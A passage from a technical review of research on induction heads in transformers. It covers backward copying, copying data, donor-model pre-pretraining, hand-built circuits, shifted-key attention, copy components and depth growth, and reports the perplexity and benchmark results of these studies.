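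If other heads did provide backup, disabling larger and larger groups of heads should do little damage at first and much more later.

### Why backward copying barely appeared

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes how a circuit for backward copying would work. In the sequence a b c b, the previous-token head stores the identity of the preceding token, a, at the first b. A later head, which the paper calls an anti-induction head, attends from the second b to the first b and copies the stored a. The circuit needs the same previous-token head as ordinary induction, but a different head after it.

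Sabry and Belz measured attention from each repeated token to its earlier occurrence and found almost none. The highest score in any of their main runs was about 0.04, in a model trained on *forward* copying. Backward snippets did not noticeably raise the score at any size.

The architecture can't be the reason, because GPT-2 can learn to copy in either direction. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to copy strings of non-repeating tokens, either forwards or backwards. After training on inputs of up to 100 tokens, it copied inputs of 101 to 200 tokens perfectly in both directions. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. Disabling those heads then reduced backward copying to zero but left forward copying intact, while disabling induction heads eliminated forward copying and left backward copying intact.

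Ordinary pre-training favours the forward direction. Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that retrieving the token after a given one was always easier than retrieving the token before it. They suggest that forward induction is more useful to models for natural text.

So models can learn backward copying when the training signal is strong enough. In Bi-Induct, the signal came from only 1% of the predicted tokens and may have been too weak, whereas the loss in the fine-tuning runs counted only the answer tokens. Bi-Induct's fixed span may also have let models reverse the snippets by position, without matching tokens. Sabry and Belz report attention scores but not copying accuracy, so a model could have learned to reverse 20 tokens without the results showing it.

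### Copying and linear regression

Bi-Induct adds a little copying to a large amount of natural text. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite extreme, a small two-layer transformer trained on only one kind of in-context task.

In one task, each sequence ranked seven images in a new random order, A > B > C and so on to G. The context listed every pair of neighbours in both orders, with a label for which image ranked higher. The model had to label one of those pairs, so it could succeed by finding the pair in the context and copying its label. After about 12,000 training steps, the loss dropped suddenly, and previous-token heads and induction heads appeared in the two layers.

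These models did not learn to reason about the ranking. They could not work out that B > D after being shown that B > C and C > D. They beat chance on pairs that included A or G, but only because an image at the end of the ranking is always higher or always lower than its neighbour. Models of the same kind did learn to infer the order when the training questions included pairs that weren't neighbours. The architecture allowed this, but copying was enough for the original task.

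The other task was linear regression. Each sequence used a new random W and gave pairs of x and Wx, and the model had to predict Wx for a new x. There was nothing to copy, and the trained models had no induction circuit; their attention spread across many positions. But when Geerts and colleagues gave these models the ranking task with no further training, the models could infer that B > D, and were more accurate for images further apart in the ranking.

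This shows that a transformer can learn from context without induction heads, and that the heads form when the data rewards copying. It also suggests that copying data could teach a model to match and copy where another strategy would generalise better. But the regression models may have done well because a ranking is a kind of line, not because they lacked induction heads. The experiment also can't show how a small share of copying data affects a model trained mostly on natural text.

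In the ranking models, the second-layer head that was most damaging to disable had a low induction score, which is another reason to be cautious about head scores. The other heads mattered in proportion to their scores only while that head was still working.

### More realistic copying data

The snippets in Bi-Induct were about as simple as copying can be, which limits what the study can show about copying data in general. Because every snippet has the same span, a head can use the shortcut described earlier and copy by distance alone. Copying by distance predicts all 20 repeated tokens, while matching predicts only 19, because the first repeated token follows the space, which hasn't occurred earlier in the snippet. Sabry and Belz scored the heads with a span of 500, where this shortcut fails, so the extra heads in the smaller models had probably learned to match, even though the snippets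 encouraged matching less than they might have.

The snippets also contain almost no ambiguity. With a vocabulary of 50,000, well under 1% of snippets would repeat a token within the first half. Copying is hardest at tokens that have already appeared with several different continuations. When Veitsman and colleagues asked large models to copy paragraphs of meaningless pseudo-Latin about 500 tokens long, nearly all the errors began at such tokens. A head trained only on snippets gets almost no training in choosing between matches.

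Random tokens are also easy to recognise, so a model could learn to copy them without copying more in natural text. Something similar happened in the HAPAX experiments, where models penalised on random sequences stopped matching prefixes only on those sequences.

Repeating natural sentences would avoid some of these problems. Lindqvist and Orvieto did this late in training, in the linear-attention models described earlier. Before then, even the best of these models had a loss 0.33 nats higher than an ordinary transformer's on rare repeated pairs whose first occurrence was at least 512 tokens back. Repeated sentences and thresholded LongCE together closed the gap, but made general language modelling slightly worse. Using both throughout training, as they did in one model, did not worsen it further.

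These results are more encouraging than Sabry and Belz's, but the architecture probably explains part of the difference. In a separate test, Lindqvist and Orvieto found that a comparable ordinary transformer learned to copy from context through standard training alone, while a linear-attention model did not do so reliably. After fine-tuning on copying, the linear-attention model could reproduce long passages accurately. Copying data may therefore help most in architectures that can copy but don't learn to do so from natural text.

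## Circuits supplied by initialisation or architecture

The methods described so far change what a model learns from and leave gradient descent to build the circuit. Developers can instead supply some or all of the circuit before training starts, through the initial weights or the architecture. Experiments that do this use no auxiliary loss, but they help show the most a model could gain if the circuit formed earlier.

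### Training in two stages

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, measured the value of an early circuit by training models in two stages. They first trained a *donor* model on a small body of text, then used its weights to initialise the main training run on English web pages. Other papers call the first stage pre-pretraining.

Between the stages, the researchers switched to a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and gave the embeddings and the output layer new random weights. This erased everything the donor had learned about particular tokens, so any remaining benefit had to come from the layers in between. An induction circuit can survive the reset because it depends only on whether two tokens are the same, and any vector can represent a token as long as every occurrence gets the same one.

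The models had 127 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 heads each. Some donors trained on English, German or Turkish text. Others trained on English with each word replaced by its part-of-speech tag, or on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets. In Shuffle-Dyck, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later, but brackets of different types can cross, as in ( [ ) ].

After 10 million words of main training, the best English donor had lowered perplexity by 45% compared with a random start. The best German and Turkish donors lowered it by 35% and 37%, so most of the benefit didn't come from knowledge of English. The reductions were 20% for part-of-speech tags and 11% for Shuffle-Dyck.

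The benefit then faded. The table gives perplexity for donors trained on 100 million words. Each row comes from separate runs with their own tokenizers, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Words of main training | Random start | English donor | Shuffle-Dyck donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 656.2 | 441.9 | 688.1 |
| 10 million | 250.4 | 137.5 | 242.6 |
| 30 million | 90.2 | 70.9 | 82.9 |
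| 100 million | 46.6 | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| 300 million | 33.2 | 32.9 | 32.2 |

The English donor's advantage fell from 45% to 21%, then 3%, and finally about 1%, which is within the variation between seeds. By then the Shuffle-Dyck donor was ahead in every seed, with perplexity 3% below that of a random start.

The timing suggests that the English donor's advantage came from induction heads. Within a single run of 100 million words, the advantage peaked at about 30%, when only the model with a donor had induction heads. Most of it disappeared between about 15 and 30 million words, as the ordinary model formed its own. For batches of 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula for natural text predicts a similar delay, with prefix matching starting to climb after about 39 million tokens, or 27 million words.

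Two-stage training with this donor doesn't reduce the total amount of training, since the donor itself needed 100 million words. A short first stage can also raise perplexity. Donors trained on only a million words of natural language raised it by 24% to 51% after 10 and 30 million words of main training, and still by 6% to 13% after 100 million. Fittschen and colleagues don't know why these donors raised perplexity.

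### Transplanting the circuit

To test whether the circuit causes the benefit, Fittschen and colleagues either copied parts of the English donor into a randomly initialised model or kept the donor and gave those parts new random weights. The donor had two previous-token heads and four induction heads. After 30 million words of main training, they measured how much of the full donor's benefit each model had.

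| Parts | Benefit when copied into a random model | Benefit left after redrawing them in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| First layer and all six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| All six circuit heads, without the first layer | 15% | 59% |

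The first layer and the six circuit heads make up only 7.7% of the model's parameters, yet they provide most of the benefit, and the donor's other weights provide little without them. The 37% for random heads shows that some of the benefit comes from trained weights of any kind.

The heads depend on the first layer to prepare the information they read. Singh and colleagues also found that the encodings had to be compatible. Transplanting the first layer and the heads together avoids a mismatch.

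The two previous-token heads also helped much more than the four induction heads, which did hardly better than random heads. These results support the theory that matching develops slowly because previous-token information is weak. They are the best evidence so far that L_prev, the loss term for previous-token attention, would improve timing more than L_match.

The donor also determined where the circuit formed. Three main runs from the same English donor, each with a different seed, developed induction heads in almost the same places. Three runs from one random starting model, with different embeddings and data order, had no induction heads in common. Şahin and colleagues had seen signs that starting weights predispose some heads to the role, but any such tendency was too weak to determine where the heads formed here. A designer can therefore probably choose the heads for an attention loss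 fairly freely.

### A circuit built by hand

Transplanted weights might still carry some hidden knowledge of language. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues wrote a four-step circuit by hand into a random model. They used measurements of the donor model, such as how strongly its heads respond, and placed the circuit's parts in the same positions as in the donor, but copied none of its weights.

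1. Three heads in the first layer attend to the current token and copy its identity into a reserved part of the vector at that position.
2. The first layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, writes the same constant vector everywhere.
3. Two previous-token heads use this constant to attend exactly one position back. They copy the identity of the token there into a second reserved part of the vector.
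4. Four induction heads compare the current token with the stored previous tokens. They copy the token at the matching position into a third reserved part, which the output layer can learn to read.

The constant in the second step matters because a previous-token head should ignore what the tokens are. Removing the output of the first layer's feed-forward network in the donor reduced the main previous-token head's attention to the preceding position from 0.99 to 0.03. Replacing the output with its average restored the head completely.

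The model marks position with rotary embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the queries and keys are otherwise constant, the match score depends only on the distance Δ between two tokens:

score(Δ) = Σ A_p · cos(θ_p · Δ − φ_p)

Here A_p is the strength of pair p, θ_p is how far it rotates per position, and φ_p is a shift the designer can choose. Setting φ_p = θ_p makes every term peak at a distance of 1. For a single pair with A = 1 and θ = 1, the score is 1 at distance 1, 0.54 at distances 0 and 2, and −0.42 at distance 3. Other pairs, which barely rotate, then subtract 0.54 at every distance. That leaves 0.46 at distance 1, zero at distances 0 and 2, and −0.96 at distance 3. A single pair would peak again near distance 7 because rotations repeat, so the circuit combines eight pairs that rotate at different speeds.

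The hand-built induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81 before any training. After training on 30 million words, the median perplexity was 70.5 with the hand-built heads, 70.9 with the full donor and 88.4 with a random start. The hand-built heads therefore gave essentially all of the donor's benefit (102%), which means the benefit doesn't require knowledge of language. The hand-built circuit also did better than the transplanted one, though it is unclear why.

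The hand-built circuit lowered perplexity by about 20% after 30 million words, which is the closest thing to a measurement of what a perfect auxiliary objective could gain from timing alone. Nobody has tested the circuit at longer budgets, but the donor's fading advantage suggests that almost none of the gain would remain by 300 million words. Special initial weights are also a strong alternative to an auxiliary loss aimed only at timing, since they add no computation to each training step. However, the recipe relies on rotary embeddings and on measurements from a trained model. Fittschen and colleagues also tested only perplexity, so they could have missed effects on few-shot learning.

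A gentler bias in the initial weights gave similarly modest results in larger models. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that alternate attention with recurrent layers, which summarise earlier text as they go and contain short convolutions that blend each token with the few before it. They initialised some of these convolutions to be biased towards the previous token, but left them free to change during training. In all six runs, at 79 and 318 million parameters, this strengthened matching in the earlier of the two attention layers they measured. It made no clear difference to perplexity. In the smaller model, recall improved over long distances but got worse over short ones.

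### Formal languages before ordinary text

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) had already used several artificial languages as a first stage of training in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. Shuffle-Dyck worked best. After about 30 million tokens of it, a one-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary model's final loss using 1.10 billion tokens in total instead of 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer.

This gain probably has little to do with induction. In the experiments by Fittschen and colleagues, the Shuffle-Dyck donor formed no induction heads in its first stage, and the model trained from it formed them no earlier than an ordinary model. That model's advantage peaked after 4 to 5 million words, before any of the models had induction heads. Hu and colleagues found that the heads most important for Shuffle-Dyck remained important after training on English, so the first stage seems to produce some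 other reusable mechanism.

Hu and colleagues also tried a first stage of training on a language of pure copying, with strings such as 1 2 3 1 2 3. It didn't help, however long that stage lasted, and neither did the copying snippets that Sabry and Belz mixed into ordinary text. Hu and colleagues attribute their result to the language's lack of nested structure and to the difficulty transformers have in learning to copy strings longer than those they trained on.

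The main run may also have been long enough for ordinary models to catch up. These models trained on 665 million tokens of English, and the formula for natural text predicts that an ordinary model would start forming induction heads after about 92 million. Even if the copying language produced an early circuit, most of its advantage would have faded before the final measurement. Hu and colleagues didn't measure induction heads, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

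Replications have made the general benefit of a first stage look less reliable. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested each combination of six European languages, two tokenizers and four bracket languages with three seeds. With their smallest model, 20 of the 48 combinations improved in all three runs, 6 got worse in all three, and 22 gave mixed results. English was the most consistent, and 7 of its 8 combinations improved in every run.

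Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that the benefit can also depend on a poor baseline. They first reproduced an earlier result in which training on the output of cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule, improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then initialised the embeddings with smaller random values, which alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0% and removed the advantage of the cellular automata stage.

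With well-chosen initial weights, a synthetic first stage still helped when it was added to training on 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. When the first stage and natural text shared a fixed compute budget, the first stage never lowered the final loss, even when only 100 million tokens of natural text were available and the ordinary model was trained on them repeatedly.

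Stern and colleagues also found that models quickly got worse at the synthetic data once training on natural text began. The induction heads studied by Fittschen and colleagues survived the switch, presumably because they also help predict natural text. A first stage can have a lasting effect only on mechanisms that are also useful for the main training data, but a model trained without that stage is likely to learn those mechanisms anyway.

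The main evidence on the other side comes from larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. Training on Shuffle-Dyck first raised average benchmark scores by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training text, while an extra stage of ordinary text had almost no effect. They estimated that Shuffle-Dyck saved at least 21 billion tokens at 3 billion parameters. However, they used only one initialisation scheme, so the objection about weak baselines still applies.

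Forming the induction circuit earlier can't explain gains that last this long. With the large batches in this study, the formula predicts that an ordinary model would start forming the circuit after about 0.7 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through the longest run. The benchmark gains appeared only with first stages that also made models better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text. Some synthetic data may therefore improve long-range copying permanently, which would be more useful than forming the same circuit sooner.

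### Direct access to the previous token

Changes to the architecture can make the circuit easier to build throughout training. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues tested a change they called smeared keys, which mixes each position's key with the key of the position before it:

new k_j = σ · k_j + (1 − σ) · k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own value of σ, between 0 and 1. In the text a b c a b, a head with σ near 0 gives position 3 the key of b but still copies c from that position. At the second b, this head can therefore match position 3 and copy c without a previous-token head.

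With smeared keys, one-layer models showed the same sudden improvement in in-context learning as deeper models. In models with two or more layers, the improvement came earlier than usual. So the previous-token step does delay the phase change. The effect was smaller in large models.

In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Mingyu Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to both keys and values (the information a head reads from a position):

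new k_j = α1 · k_j + α2 · k_(j−1)

new v_j = β1 · v_j + β2 · v_(j−1)

A head set up for induction has α1 = 0, α2 = 1, β1 = 1 and β2 = 0. At the start of training, α1 and β1 are random numbers between 0 and 1, with α2 = 1 − α1 and β2 = 1 − β1. About 4% of key-value pairs therefore begin with α1 below 0.2 and β1 above 0.8, close to the induction setting. These pairs still have to learn what to match and copy, but they do not depend on another layer.

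A one-layer model with shifted keys and values learned induction on artificial repeated sequences much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. It was no better at memorising fixed three-token sequences, which suggests that the shift helps with induction in particular.

The method also improved large language models. At 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 36.5% to 38.6%. At 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, it rose from 38.1% to 38.8%. Each of these models was trained only once, but a 1.5-billion-parameter version had a lower training loss than the ordinary model with each of the five seeds.

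This advantage didn't fade as the donor's did. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's lead in validation loss had not shrunk after 30 billion tokens, although an ordinary model of this kind should start forming its own circuit within the first billion. The lasting gain must therefore come from something other than having the circuit earlier. Perhaps the change frees heads that would otherwise have to carry previous-token information, or lets the model run more kinds of induction at once.

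It could also have little to do with induction. At a very high learning rate, the ordinary model's training broke down in all five runs while the modified model kept learning, so the change seems to make training more stable in general. Xu and colleagues didn't measure copying or induction heads in the large models. In the 2.9-billion-parameter model, only 17 of 128 key-value pairs ended up taking the key mainly from the previous token and the value mainly from the current one, as induction requires.

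More general ways of mixing neighbouring tokens have similar benefits. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes Canon layers, which add information from the three preceding tokens at several points in the network. They substantially improved performance on synthetic tasks even when the mixing weights were random and fixed. A sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), argues that attention over the whole text is an inefficient way to move information between neighbours. Since random mixing works, at least part of the benefit probably comes from moving information between nearby tokens with little compute, and the previous-token step is one use of this.

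### A separate component for copying

*Copy-Paste Language Models*, by Nathan Godey and Yoav Artzi, makes the output step of the induction circuit easier by adding a component that points to an earlier position and predicts the token there. Ordinary models have to turn a copied token into a prediction through the output layer, which scores the whole vocabulary.

The component computes weights α over the positions in the text so far, in the same way as an attention head. The probability it gives a token v is the total weight on positions where v occurs:

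p_copy(v) = Σ α(t, j), over all positions j that hold v

The final prediction mixes this with the ordinary output:

p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_ordinary(v) + λ · p_copy(v)

The model computes λ separately at each position. The output layer assigns a probability c to copying, and the copying component can put a share s of its attention on a "nothing to copy" option, so λ = c · (1 − s).

In the earlier Zorbix example, if c is 0.5 and s is 0.2 at the second "Zor", then λ is 0.4. If the ordinary output gives "bix" a probability of 0.1 and the copying component gives it 0.9, the final probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. To find the first "bix", the copying component needs a key at that position that reflects the preceding "Zor", so the rest of the model still has to do the previous-token step. The training loss is the ordinary next-token loss, with no extra term to encourage copying.

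Godey and Artzi trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The head counts given earlier, 4 with the copying component and 13 to 15 without it, were measured in the 1.7-billion-parameter models with a threshold of 0.3 and repeated random sequences totalling 128 tokens.

The advantage in copying grew with sequence length. On sequences totalling 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model's loss on the repeated half was 13.8 nats per token, worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability. The model with the copying component predicted the repeated half almost perfectly.

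A count of induction heads excludes the copying component, which performs the same function as an induction head but sits outside the attention layers. The count is therefore a poor proxy for comparing copying ability across architectures.

The component also improved the models' general performance. Among the full-attention models with 1.7 billion parameters, the one with the component reached the ordinary model's final loss using 20% fewer tokens, though it used about 3% more computation per token. It averaged 63.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for the ordinary model. The largest gain was on LAMBADA, where the missing last word often appears earlier in the passage. After fine-tuning on instructions, it solved 33.1% of school mathematics problems, compared with 28.9% for the ordinary model.

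Much of this improvement seems to come from a better training signal. The output layer shrinks the gradient by more than 99% as it passes back from the predictions to the rest of the model, while the path through the copying component preserves up to 85% of it early in a text. When Godey and Artzi blocked the gradient along this path, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read text one byte at a time have a vocabulary of only 257 symbols, so their output layer has no such bottleneck, and the copying component didn't help them.

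This fits the suggestion by Singh and colleagues that a large vocabulary makes copying slower to learn. It also suggests that L_copy, the loss term for copying, might be less effective than the formula implies, because its signal passes through the same output layer and so through the same bottleneck.

### Growing a model's depth

Growing a model during training gives some of its layers heads that already work. Kapl and colleagues grew a 3-billion-parameter model from four layers to 36. At intervals during training, they duplicated four layers near the middle, along with the optimiser's running averages for those weights. The originals and copies then trained separately.

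The twelve strongest induction heads in the finished model descended from four heads in the original four layers. Two of those four were already strong before the first duplication, and they produced ten of the twelve. Early duplications disrupted prefix matching, but it recovered quickly and ended higher than in the ordinary model.

To compare how much the models relied on these heads, Kapl and colleagues disabled 9% of the heads in each model, choosing either the strongest induction heads or the strongest function-vector heads and sparing the top heads of the other kind. In the ordinary model, disabling the function-vector heads harmed prediction of later tokens more. In the grown model, disabling the induction heads became more harmful than disabling the function-vector heads further into the text.

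Depth growth also has an advantage over most ways of strengthening induction, because it didn't make the model worse overall at general language modelling. The grown model used about 26% less training compute than the ordinary one, since it was shallow for part of the run. It was worse at predicting the first tokens of a text but caught up at around the thousandth token, and its average loss over the whole text was lower.

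The duplicated induction heads may not be the reason. In a separate task, models had to label images using examples whose labels changed in every sequence, so the answer could only come from the context. A grown 12-layer model and an ordinary four-layer model both learned this sooner than an ordinary 12-layer model, so the earlier learning may have come from starting shallow. To isolate the effect of the heads, one could grow two models in the same way but randomise the weights of the induction heads in one model's new layers after each duplication, much as Fittschen and colleagues did with their donor.
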